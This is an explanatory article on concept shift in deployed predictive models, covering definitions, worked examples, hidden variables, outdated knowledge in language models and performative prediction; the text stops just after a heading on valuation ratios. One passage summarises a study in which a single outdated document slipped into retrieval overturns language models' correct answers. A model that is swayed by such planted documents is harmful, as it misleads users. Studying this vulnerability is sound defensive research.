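# Concept shift in deployed models: when the same inputs come to mean different outcomes

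## What it means for the relationship between inputs and outcomes to change

Concept shift is a change, after training, in the relationship between a predictive model's inputs and the outcomes it predicts. For instance, a lender's model learns how often applicants with a given income and credit history repay their loans. If a recession then makes the same kinds of applicants default more often, the model keeps predicting the old repayment rates because it has not changed.

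Most such models come from supervised learning. A developer collects many examples, each pairing an input x (a set of measurements) with the outcome y that followed it, and an algorithm searches a family of functions for the one with the lowest average error on those examples. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that wants to predict heart disease from cholesterol. At each cholesterol level, the best possible classifier picks the more probable outcome, "healthy" or "disease". It therefore has to learn p(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the input, or at least which outcome is more probable. Theorems limit how far a classifier's error on new cases can exceed its error on the training sample, but they assume that both sets of cases come from the same distribution. Kouw and Loog note that the standard limit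 no longer holds when the distributions differ.

### Splitting the joint distribution

Write p(x, y) for the joint distribution, the probability of meeting input x together with outcome y. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is how often each outcome occurs, and p(x|y) is how often each input occurs among cases with a given outcome. The source is the training data, and the target is the data the model receives in use. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between source and target.

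- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives the case of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons.
- **Label shift:** p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. A disease becomes more common, say, while the symptoms it causes remain what they were.
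- **Concept shift:** p(y|x) changes. If p(x) stays exactly as it was, this is pure concept shift.

Kouw and Loog use "concept shift" only for the pure case, where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs, p(x), does not. The general definition in González, Moreo and Sebastiani's survey of usage, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), allows p(x) to change as well, which makes it more useful for real data. Chen, Joshi and colleagues give a medical example in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2021). One-year relative survival with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, rose from 69% in 1973 to 82% in 2013, which they attribute to better treatment. A model that had learned only the 1973 relationship would underestimate the chance of survival for a 2013 patient with an identical record.

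The listed definitions overlap, because label shift nearly always changes p(y|x) too, as González and colleagues point out. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, and 80% of flu patients cough, compared with 20% of the others. Among patients who cough, the share with flu is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If flu spreads to 30% of patients and the coughing rates stay the same, that share becomes 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. The way flu causes coughing hasn't changed, but the right prediction for a coughing patient has changed from "no flu" to "flu". The exception is when the input determines the outcome with certainty, because p(y|x) then stays at 0 or 1 however common each outcome becomes.

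What separates the three kinds in practice is how much a developer can repair without new outcomes. The error of any model on the target equals its error on the source if each source example counts with the weight p<sub>T</sub>(x, y) / p<sub>S</sub>(x, y), where S stands for source and T for target (and provided that the source contains every kind of case that the target does). Kouw and Loog take each shift in turn and cancel whatever has stayed constant:

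- under covariate shift the weight reduces to p<sub>T</sub>(x) / p<sub>S</sub>(x), which a developer can estimate from inputs alone;
- under label shift it reduces to p<sub>T</sub>(y) / p<sub>S</sub>(y), and Dive into Deep Learning describes a way to estimate this from the model's predictions on new inputs together with its known pattern of mistakes;
- under pure concept shift p<sub>T</sub>(y|x) / p<sub>S</sub>(y|x) remains, and estimating it takes labelled outcomes from the target.

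The flu clinic's problem involves a change in p(y|x), but it is comparatively mild because the form of the change is known except for one number.

Pure concept shift, in which p(x) stays the same, is best thought of as a limiting case. Dive into Deep Learning describes an extreme version in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. In a more realistic example from Kouw and Loog, a model sorts flu patients into "remission" and "complications", and the people assigning the labels later start to count further conditions as complications. The patients need not differ. But most changes in the world affect several factors at once. Four decades of better myeloma treatment, for example, presumably came with changes in who was diagnosed and how early, which would alter p(x) too.

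In *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, Khan and Sadaoui (2026) call a change in both p(x) and p(y|x) "mixed drift" and give credit-card fraud as the example. They class the holiday spending habits of honest customers as the change in p(y|x) and the new tactics of fraudsters as the change in p(x). One could also argue for the opposite assignment, since holiday shopping alters which purchases occur, and a new tactic can make a kind of purchase that once looked harmless suspicious. Each probably changes both distributions, so the factorisation, though mathematically exact, does not assign each real event to a single factor.

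### A shop with two types of customer

A small example shows how a change in p(y|x) affects a model's errors. Half of a shop's customers are type A and half are type B. During training, a type A customer buys with probability 0.8 and a type B customer with probability 0.3. The model's only input is the customer's type, so it makes the fewest errors by predicting "buys" for A and "does not buy" for B. It is wrong about the 20% of A who don't buy and the 30% of B who do, so its error rate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 25%.

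Later, type A customers start to buy with probability 0.4. The mix of customers stays the same, so this is pure concept shift. The old model still predicts "buys" for type A and is now wrong about 60% of them, which brings its overall error to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 45%. The best possible model for the new probabilities would predict "does not buy" for everyone, with an error of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 35%.

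The old model's error has thus risen by 20 points. Ten of these are avoidable error, which the best model for the new relationship would not make. The other 10 arise because the task has become harder. A customer who buys with probability 0.4 is less predictable than one who buys with probability 0.8, and retraining on the same inputs cannot remove that error. Attributing the whole rise to the outdated model would make the possible improvement from an update look twice as large as it is.

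If the probability that type A buys falls only to 0.6, the old model's error rises to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 35%. But "buys" is still the better guess for A, so even the best new model would make the same yes-or-no predictions and could not avoid any of the increase.

The table adds two further cases, one in which both types change and one in which only the customer mix does.

| Situation | Share of A | A buys | B buys | Old model's error | Best possible error | Avoidable error |
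|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| A falls far | 50% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 45% | 35% | 10 points |
| A falls a little | 50% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| A and B both fall | 50% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Only the mix changes | 20% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 28% | 28% | 0 |

In the fourth row both buying probabilities have dropped by 0.2 and the error rate has not moved, because B has become easier to predict by as much as A has become harder. A steady error rate is therefore no proof of a steady relationship. The last row is covariate shift: the error goes up a little, since the less predictable type now makes up most of the trade, but the model remains the best one available. (That holds because this model can represent the true relationship for every type. A model that had learned about B from a handful of cases, or that forced a straight line through a curve,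 could do badly under covariate shift and would have avoidable error to show for it.)

Many models give a probability along with the guess, and when A falls to 0.6, the old model still gives 0.8 for type A, which is now wrong. The model is no longer calibrated. Chen and colleagues call a model calibrated if, among all cases to which it gives the same probability, the outcome occurs in that proportion. If the shop posts a voucher only to customers with at least a 70% chance of buying, it will use the old model's probabilities to send vouchers to all type A customers, when none of them should get one.

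A different measure of error shows the damage. Suppose the shop scores a stated probability q by its squared distance from the outcome, with 1 for a purchase and 0 for no purchase. If the true probability is p, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term comes from the customer's unpredictability, and the second is avoidable error. When A falls to 0.6, the avoidable error averaged over all customers is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.02, out of a total rise of 0.06 (from 0.185 to 0.245). When A falls to 0.4, it is 0.08 out of a rise of 0.12. Avoidable error therefore depends on what the predictions are for, and it can be zero on one measure but positive on another.

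Kouw and Loog define the same quantity generally as the target error of the model from the source minus the target error of the best target model. They also reproduce an upper limit on it, which, leaving aside a term for the complexity of the models, is the sum of two parts. The first measures how differently the source and target inputs are distributed, based on how often pairs of classifiers disagree on each. The second is the smallest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier can reach. Under pure concept shift the first part is zero, leaving only the second. In the shop, with A at 0.4, the old model has the smallest combined error, 25% + 45% = 70%. A limit of 70 points is of little practical use when the actual loss is 10, but it does show that identical input distributions can still allow a large avoidable error.

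### How the change unfolds over time

Researchers usually distinguish four patterns, and Khan and Sadaoui give the current textbook version of them.

In a sudden change, a new relationship replaces the old one at a single moment. For example, after a machine part breaks, the same sensor readings correspond to different output.

In a gradual change, the old and new relationships alternate for a while, with the new one taking a growing share. Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, describe a measuring device that malfunctions only occasionally at first, until the faulty mode becomes the usual one. They model this with a number α that declines from 1 to 0. At any moment, a fraction α of the examples follow the old rule and the rest follow the new one.

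An incremental change passes through intermediate stages. For example, as the climate shifts, the harvest a farmer can expect from a given field changes gradually over the years.

A recurring change brings back an earlier relationship. For example, shoppers spend differently in the holiday season, return to normal in January, and repeat the pattern the next year.

Khan and Sadaoui mention that some researchers treat incremental change as a variety of gradual change, and the shop example illustrates why. Suppose the probability that a type A customer buys changes gradually from 0.8 to 0.4, with each customer following the old rule or the new one at random. Halfway through, when α is one half, a type A customer buys with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. An incremental decline also passes through 0.6, and nobody could tell the two apart from a record of types and purchases at that moment.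 The distinction is meaningful only if the old and new rules apply in recognisable stretches, such as whole days, or if each rule is deterministic, so that a mixture of them looks like noise.

Dive into Deep Learning says that extreme shifts are rare in practice and that tasks usually keep changing slowly, but it supports this with examples, not measurements. Some of the examples, such as the slow wear of a traffic camera's lens, look at least as much like changes in the inputs as changes in what the inputs mean.

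### Where the terms come from, and where they conflict

An older name for concept shift is "concept drift". *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) is an early use of the term. It gives the examples of a fox that must revise its picture of a rabbit when the rabbit's coat changes with the season, and of signs of rain that stop predicting it after a volcanic eruption. In their field, "concept" had the narrow sense of a rule that divides objects into members and non-members of a class.

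Their program, STAGGER, learned such rules from descriptions of objects by size, colour and shape. In one test the correct rule was first "small and red", then "green or circular", then "medium or large". Accuracy fell immediately after each switch and recovered as the program revised its rule. Recovery took considerably longer when the program had more than four times as much training on each rule. Schlimmer and Granger also pointed out that a single wrong prediction may be noise or may be the first sign that the rule has begun to drift. They returned to this problem the same year in *Beyond Incremental Processing* (1986), and it remains a difficulty in the field.

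In a 1996 paper in *Machine Learning*, Widmer and Kubat linked drift to "hidden contexts", circumstances that affect the outcome but are missing from the inputs. They observed that "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa. Because contexts can recur, their programs stored old rules for reuse.

The vocabulary of shifts came from a partly separate line of work on training and test sets that differ. González and colleagues credit two works with the scheme that sorts shifts by which of p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) change. The first is *Dataset shift in machine learning*, a volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues (2009), which opens with a chapter by Amos Storkey on how training and test sets can differ. The second is *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* by Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012).

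Researchers have not fully adopted the unified terminology. The most troublesome conflict is over "label shift", which Chen and colleagues use for a change in p(y|x), which most of the literature calls concept shift. In their example, y rises with x in one hospital and falls with x in another. Label shift in the usual sense also has many other names, including "prior probability shift", "target shift", "class-prior change" and "global drift".

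Some writers use "concept drift" more broadly than others. Khan and Sadaoui apply it to any change in p(x, y), so they use "real drift" for a change in p(y|x) and "virtual drift" for a change in p(x) alone. Webb, Lee and colleagues use "concept shift" whenever a model learned from one distribution has to work on a different one. The abstract of *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*, by Storkey (who also wrote the opening chapter of the 2009 volume) and Sugiyama, applies even "covariate shift" to every case in which training and test data come from different distributions. A claim that a method "handles concept drift" or "corrects label shift" therefore means little until the reader has checked which probability the writer allows to change.

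## What makes the relationship change

The probability p(y|x) can change even when the process that produces the outcome stays the same. A model's inputs describe each case incompletely, so the relationship it learns is an average over the circumstances they leave out. That average can change when those circumstances become more or less common.

### A hidden variable becomes more or less common

Let u stand for one of these circumstances, a hidden variable (or, for Widmer and Kubat, a "hidden context"). By the rules of probability,

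p(y|x) = Σ<sub>u</sub> p(y|x, u) p(u|x)

where the sum runs over the possible values of u. The factor p(y|x, u) is the probability of the outcome for someone who knows both x and u, and p(u|x) is how common each value of u is among inputs that look identical to the model. Suppose the outcome has probability 0.9 if u is present and 0.2 if it is absent. When 10% of identical-looking inputs have u, p(y|x) is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. When the share rises to 60%, p(y|x) becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The 0.9 and the 0.2 have not changed. For a lender, u might be whether the applicant's employer is about to cut jobs, which no application form records.

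A yes-or-no model fitted at the start predicts "no" for these inputs. It is wrong 27% of the time at first and 62% of the time later. By then, the best replacement without u would predict "yes" and be wrong 38% of the time. A model with u as an input would predict "yes" where u is present and "no" where it is absent. Without any retraining, its error would be 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 19% at first and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 14% later.

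The change may or may not show in the inputs, depending on how u is connected to them. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes three causal patterns. If u affects the outcome and the outcome affects the inputs, as a disease affects symptoms, a change in u produces label shift. If u affects only the inputs, which then determine the outcome, a change in u produces covariate shift. If u affects both the inputs and the outcome directly, it is a confounder, and p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) can all change together. In a fourth pattern, not among the paper's three, u affects the outcome but is unrelated to the inputs, so a change in u produces pure concept shift.

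*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) uses structural causal models to determine when adding u to the inputs restores stability. These models give each variable an equation for how it depends on its direct causes and on chance. In one example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, but the effect of the treatment on a patient of given severity does not. A model with severity among its inputs is therefore safe from this change.

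A model can fail if the equation for the outcome itself changes. For example, patients who take a drug for a long time may develop resistance, so the same dose has a different effect on the same patient. Barboza and colleagues call a change in this equation "target drift", and they show that it can leave the distribution of the inputs, p(x), unchanged when the outcome does not feed back into any of them. The change can also occur in an intermediate step. Suppose advertising brings people into a shop and some of them buy. If the advertisements stop bringing people in, a model that predicts sales from advertising fails, but one that predicts sales from the number of visitors still holds.

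So u has to be measurable at prediction time, and the equation for the outcome has to stay the same. The training data must also contain enough cases with each value of u. If u had never been present during training, no algorithm could have learned the 0.9.

Developers more often have a proxy, a variable that carries some information about u. Suppose a signal is on in 80% of cases with u and in 20% of cases without it. A model fitted when u's share is 10% will give the outcome a probability of 0.42 when the signal is on and 0.22 when it is off. Once u's share is 60%, the true values are 0.80 and 0.39. On the squared measure used for the shop in the previous section, the avoidable error is then about 0.096, compared with about 0.123 if the model had no signal and zero if it had u itself. A fairly good proxy has removed only about a fifth of the avoidable error, because the probability of u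 given the signal depends on how common u is.

Reddy and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that adding inputs informative about u reduces concept shift. They test the idea on benchmark datasets with tasks such as predicting who receives food stamps or who returns to hospital, using environments, such as US states, that were absent from training. In these new environments, XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, reached 69.9% accuracy when it used only clear causes of the outcome and 77.0% when it used every available input. Accuracy in the familiar environments also rose, from 81.2% to 85.2%, so more than half of that gain has nothing to do with shift. The rest came from a smaller loss of accuracy on moving to new environments, which fell from about 11 points to 8. For three of the five methods, however, the full set of inputs did slightly worse in new environments than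 a middle set of "arguably causal" inputs. The shifts here are between places, not over time, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how fast it degrades a deployed model.

Hidden variables are a plausible explanation for many historical cases, including structural change in the stock market and changes in shopping during the 2020 pandemic. This explanation is hard to confirm because the hidden variable is, by definition, missing from the model's data.

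### New definitions and new treatments

Sometimes the label changes meaning. Dive into Deep Learning lists diagnostic criteria for mental illness, job titles and what is fashionable as categories whose use changes over time. It adds that the usual name for a soft drink differs between regions of the United States, so a model trained in one region would give the wrong word in another.

Suppose doctors diagnose a condition when a blood reading is 140 or higher, and a committee then lowers the threshold to 130. The probability of a diagnosis rises from 0 to 1 for a patient with a reading of 135, but doesn't change for patients at 120 or 150. This kind of concept shift can be unusually easy to repair, because a developer who still has the old readings can relabel them under the new rule and retrain the model. If the diagnosis rests on a clinician's judgement instead of a recorded number, somebody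 has to re-examine the old cases.

When a new treatment changes patients' outcomes, researchers cannot relabel old records to match. Nobody knows how the myeloma patients of 1973 would have fared under the care of 2013.

Treatment is also a common hidden variable. Chen and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk than other pneumonia patients, contrary to the medical literature. The patients with asthma were much more likely to have received intensive care, which is u in the formula above, and the model did not account for it. The low risk may have been quite accurate as a forecast under the hospitals' existing practice. It would have stopped being accurate as soon as a hospital acted on it and treated asthma patients as low-risk cases.

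*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) gives some idea of how often medical answers change. It assigns a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information to each review by Cochrane, an organisation that weighs all the studies on a medical question. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them, or a third. Another 12,122 reviews had never been updated, so this rate applies only to questions that somebody saw reason to revisit. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite answer.

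### The facts change and a language model's answer does not

A language model stores a relationship between questions and answers. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, by Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), includes the question of who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. The right answer was Luis Enrique. Llama 2, whose training data ends in September 2022 at the latest according to the paper, named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before then. When a question doesn't include a year, its text is the same whenever someone asks it, and the date of asking acts as a hidden variable.

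In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the problem using clinical guidelines, the official recommendations of medical societies. They started from about 23,000 articles, linked successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, and used language models to extract and check points on which a new version contradicted an old one. This produced 721 multiple-choice questions, each offering the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

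GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the superseded one 15.1% and one of the two invented ones 2.9%. Most of the remaining responses were invalid. The superseded recommendation accounted for 84% of its wrong choices, compared with about a third if it had guessed at random among the three wrong options. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B made more mistakes of every kind, and 64% of its wrong choices were the superseded recommendation. GPT-5 has since had several successors, so the rates for current models will be different.

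Vladika and colleagues asked eight models 512 questions whose verdicts had changed, and the models gave the old verdict in 32% to 41% of answers. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would pick the old one a third of the time, so those percentages are weak evidence that the models had memorised outdated medicine. The models' explanations are somewhat better evidence, since many of them cited old reviews.

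A model's answers can be out of date even for the period its training data covers. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) shows the problem even more plainly, in a test of base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. The test asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. The models gave the answer that was right at the end of their training data for 4% of prompts and a real but older one for 81%.

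A likely reason is that old facts have had more time to accumulate mentions. Vladika and colleagues counted how often each Cochrane review's title appeared in the open training corpus of OLMo 2, and the earlier reviews had the most mentions. Training averages over texts from many dates, so the average lags behind the present. If this explanation is right, a later cutoff alone will reduce the problem but not remove it.

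A model's confidence also doesn't show which of its answers are out of date. Elbadry and colleagues asked six open models about 1,342 facts with dated histories, such as heads of government, coaches and company owners. They then tested whether existing methods that look for signs of error, uncertainty or inconsistency could identify the facts that had changed. These methods had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.56. AUROC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen changed fact than to a randomly chosen unchanged one, and 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations to recognise changed facts reached 0.80 to 0.93.

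The model presumably contains no sign of events that happened after its training, and the classifier probably picks up which facts are of a kind that will have changed by now. A baseline that used only how often each kind of fact changes did fairly well. If 20% of the answers could be checked, it would have found 49% of the outdated ones, compared with 63% for the classifier.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system finds documents and gives them to the model with the question. This amounts to measuring the hidden variable, because the question and a current document together usually determine the answer, and their relationship to it is stable. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested this with 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. Given a current document, the models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials.

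But search engines also return old documents. Ahmed and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly without help and added one outdated document, with no instruction to trust it. The document overturned 30% of the right answers in a Llama model and 37% in a Qwen model. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. Retrieval is useful because models readily follow documents, but this also makes them vulnerable to outdated ones. Knowing more gives a model little protection. In a stress test, a single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right.

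The models rarely worked out from dates whether a document was still valid. In 50 of the cases, the experimenters kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, so that the document was valid in one version and superseded in the other. The models' answers hardly changed. When the prompt stated when the old advice had ceased to apply, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in at least 47. The models could therefore use a stated period of validity, but most web pages carry no notice that they have expired.

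Tests show that live web search makes models much more accurate on questions about fast-changing facts, but they still get many wrong. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on such questions with and without search. Search raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 from 48.6% to 70.1% and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 34.0% to 64.6%. Many of the questions came from a set that its designers had refined until leading models failed, so accuracy would be higher on everyday questions.

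Hu and colleagues reran the failed questions with only the pages that contained the answer. If the model then succeeded, they attributed the original failure to distraction by the other retrieved pages. Distraction was the main cause of failure for the two best models. The search had usually found the right page, but the model went wrong in choosing between it and the others. In the medical test by Guan and colleagues, one search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy by 5.6 points and another lowered it by 3.2, from a baseline of 79.7% in that part of the study. They attribute the poor results mainly to conflicts among the retrieved documents.

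Reference answers go out of date in the same way. Hu and colleagues checked the answer keys of the question sets they had used and found that 76% of the errors were answers that had been right when written. A developer who scores a model against such a key will count some correct answers as mistakes.

### People adapt to the model

Using a model can itself change the relationship, unlike the causes described so far, because people who know that a model is used to assess them have a reason to change its inputs. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers. Once the lender starts to approve loans based on footwear, all applicants wear Oxfords, but none of them is any more creditworthy.

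A single adaptation by applicants can change both p(x) and p(y|x). Suppose half the applicants wear Oxfords and repay with probability 0.9, and the other half wear sneakers and repay with probability 0.6. If everyone in sneakers switches to Oxfords, the share of applicants in Oxfords rises from 50% to 100%, which is a change in p(x). The probability of repayment among people in Oxfords falls from 0.9 to 0.75, which is a change in p(y|x). The overall repayment rate stays at 75%. The second change causes the damage, because the model still assigns 0.9 to everyone.

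People have a stronger reason to adapt in fraud and in phishing, the use of deceptive messages and web addresses to steal information. In *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, Fernando and Komninos (2026) took about 10,000 web addresses from each of four datasets, covering 2016, 2019, 2021 and 2024. They described each address by up to 75 features, such as its characters, its domain and whether it redirects the visitor. They trained classifiers on addresses from one year and tested them on addresses from later years. The table gives the percentage of phishing addresses detected by a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

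| Tested on | Trained on the same year | Trained on 2016 | Trained on 2019 | Trained on 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 83.1% | 56.2% | – | – |
| 2021 | 78.4% | 65.9% | 75.9% | – |
| 2024 | not reported | 56.9% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The classifier trained on 2016 data detected 30 points less in 2019 than in 2016. About 3 of those points reflect a harder task, since even a classifier trained on 2019 data detected slightly less in 2019 than the 2016 one had in 2016. Fresh training data would have recovered roughly the other 27. For 2021, the same subtraction gives 8 points of added difficulty and 12 or 13 of avoidable loss. These figures somewhat understate the loss, because the old classifier also raised more false alarms than the fresh ones.

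Fernando and Komninos define changes in p(x) and p(y|x) but do not measure them separately, and the detection rates alone can't show how much of each occurred. If criminals start to use a form of address that hardly anyone used in 2016, p(x) changes, and the old classifier fails for lack of examples. A change in p(y|x) occurs if they start to use short, plain addresses that in 2016 belonged almost entirely to honest businesses. The old classifier then fails because what it learned is no longer true. Telling the two apart would require comparing the share of phishing in 2016 and 2019 among addresses with nearly identical features. Even then, p(y|x) would be affected by each dataset's overall share of phishing, which reflects how somebody assembled the dataset.

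The false alarms suggest that criminals are not the only cause of the decline. The classifier trained on 2016 data wrongly flagged 10.8% of legitimate addresses from 2016 and 21.4% of those from 2019. Criminals don't control the addresses of honest websites, so either the ordinary web had changed or the datasets' compilers had collected addresses differently. Steady adaptation by criminals also doesn't easily explain why the 2016 classifier did better on 2021 data than on 2019 data. The study shows that old phishing detectors become much less useful on newer collections of addresses, but it is weaker evidence about how much of that decline is due to criminals responding to detectors.

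Fernando and Komninos also recovered part of the loss without retraining the forest. They added a check that compares each address with known phishing and legitimate addresses and reverses the classification if the address looks too much like the opposite class. This raised the 2016 classifier's detection rate in 2019 from 56.2% to 74.3% and lowered its false alarms to 9.1%. Evidently, some of the differences between the two classes in 2016 still held in 2019.

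### The model's own decisions change the outcomes

A model can also change p(y|x) when no one is trying to evade it. Hospitals predict which patients will deteriorate so they can prevent it, and if they succeed, the prediction turns out wrong. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "performative" for predictions that affect the outcomes they predict.

People usually retrain a model that has become inaccurate, but the new model then changes the outcomes again. Suppose patients of a certain type have a 60% risk of complications under ordinary care, and staff give more attention to patients with a higher predicted risk, r. If each point of predicted risk reduces the actual risk by s points, the actual risk is 0.6 − s × r. The hospital retrains the model after each round, which sets the next prediction equal to the risk just observed.

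With s = 0.5, the first model predicts 0.6, and the extra care brings the actual risk down to 0.3. The retrained model predicts 0.3, so staff take less extra care and the risk rises to 0.45. The next two retrainings bring the risk to 0.375 and then 0.4125, and it eventually settles at 0.4. At that point the model predicts the risk that results from its prediction, so further retraining doesn't change it.

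With s = 1.2, the sequence does not settle. The prediction that would reproduce itself is about 0.273, but a model that starts nearby at 0.3 leads to 0.24, then 0.312, 0.226 and 0.329, and the swings keep growing until they reach some practical limit. Each round multiplies the distance from the self-reproducing value by −s, so retraining in this example settles only if s is below 1, meaning that outcomes respond less than one for one to predictions. Perdomo and colleagues identified conditions under which repeated retraining converges for a broader class of models, as Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) note in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*.

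The equilibrium prediction of 0.4 is a correct forecast, but it is the risk for patients who receive extra care because of that prediction. A manager who mistook it for their risk under ordinary care would underestimate what these patients need.

Mishler and Dalmasso prove that deployment alone can cause concept shift. They assume that the population stays the same in every respect, including how each person would fare under either of two decisions, such as granting or refusing a loan. Let μ<sub>1</sub> be the probability of the outcome if the lender grants the loan, μ<sub>0</sub> the probability if it refuses, and π the probability that it grants the loan, all for applicants who are alike in every relevant way. The probability of the outcome for these applicants is then

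(1 − π) μ<sub>0</sub> + π μ<sub>1</sub>

and averaging this over everyone with the same inputs gives p(y|x). It is the hidden-variable formula again, with the decision in the place of u. A lender introduces a model in order to change its decisions, so π changes, and p(y|x) generally changes with it.

A simulation shows the consequence for fairness. The model predicts whether loan applicants will become homeowners, and its only useful input is whether they have a high income. The applicants belong to two groups, one with fewer high earners. The model meets a standard called equality of predictive values, which requires a given prediction to be right equally often in both groups. Low-income applicants become homeowners with probability 0.30 without a loan and 0.81 with one, and at first lenders approve 30% of them in each group. About 45% of all low-income applicants therefore become homeowners.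 The model predicts that none of them will, so it is right about 55% of the time for low-income applicants in both groups.

After deployment, loan officers approve more applicants with a negative prediction, but only in the poorer group, perhaps as a form of affirmative action. If the approval rate for these applicants rises from 30% to 90%, 76% of them become homeowners. The negative prediction is then correct for only 24% of them, while it is still correct for 55% in the other group. The model was fair by the chosen standard and is now unfair, although neither the model nor the applicants have changed.

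Other fairness standards that compare predictions with observed outcomes can fail in the same way. Demographic parity is unaffected because it requires only that both groups receive positive predictions equally often, whatever the outcomes. The evidence is a proof and simulations, with no measurements from a real lender, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how large it usually is. In the example, the model fails the fairness test because the poorer group got more loans and more homes, so an auditor who looked only at the test might wrongly conclude that deployment had harmed that group.

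Mishler and Dalmasso propose that the model instead predict the outcome that would follow without the intervention. In the hospital example, that is the 60% risk under ordinary care. This risk stays the same however staff respond, so their response would not make retraining necessary. But it is hard to estimate from records in which many patients received extra care. The records must include everything that influenced both the decision to intervene and the outcome, or a hidden variable will distort the estimate. They must also include enough patients of each type who did not receive the intervention. If hospitals had given intensive care to nearly every pneumonia patient with asthma, their records would contain almost no such patients who went without it.

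## Share valuation ratios and returns since 1927

Investors have long judged whether shares are cheap by comparing their price with what companies pay out or earn. The dividend-price ratio, or dividend yield, is a year's dividends divided by the current price. The price-earnings ratio is the price divided by a year's profits. When prices rise faster than dividends and profits, the yield falls and the price-earnings ratio rises.

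For much of the twentieth century, high yields on the US stock market tended to precede high returns, and many economists used the yield to forecast returns. In the 1990s the yield fell to levels that implied years of losses under the old relationship, yet prices kept rising for most of the decade. Economists still disagree about whether the relationship changed, whether only the yield changed, or whether the relationship was ever strong.

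### Why a high yield should mean high returns

If dividends grow at a constant rate g and investors require a constant return r, the share price is next year's dividend divided by r − g. The dividend yield is therefore r − g, so a yield of 4% and growth of 5% give investors a return of 9% a year. If growth is the same at all times, a higher yield means a higher return.

Campbell and Shiller derived a version in 1988 that lets returns and growth vary:

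dp<sub>t</sub> = μ + E<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>j≥1</sub> ρ<sup>j−1</sup> [(r<sub>t+j</sub> − r̄) − (Δd<sub>t+j</sub> − g)]

In this formula, dp<sub>t</sub> is the logarithm of the dividend-price ratio in year t, and μ is its long-run average. The log return is r<sub>t</sub>, with average r̄, and Δd<sub>t</sub> is the growth of log dividends, with average g. E<sub>t</sub> is the expectation in year t, and ρ is a constant slightly below 1. The formula is close to an accounting identity, so if the dividend-price ratio is above its average, future returns must be above their average, or dividend growth must be below its average, or both.

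In US data the dividend yield has hardly predicted dividend growth, so any predictive power it has must be mostly for returns. Calonaci, Kapetanios and Price point out in *Stock returns predictability with unstable predictors* (2022) that predictable returns are compatible with an efficient market, because the return investors require can vary over time.

The usual test is a regression of next year's return on this year's ratio:

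r<sub>t+1</sub> − r̄ = κ (dp<sub>t</sub> − μ) + ε<sub>t+1</sub>

The input x is the log ratio, the outcome y is next year's log return, and ε is the part of the return that the ratio does not predict. The slope κ determines how the mean of p(y|x) varies with x. Because x is a logarithm, halving the ratio lowers x by 0.69 whatever the starting level.

### A slope that shrinks when the periods are pooled

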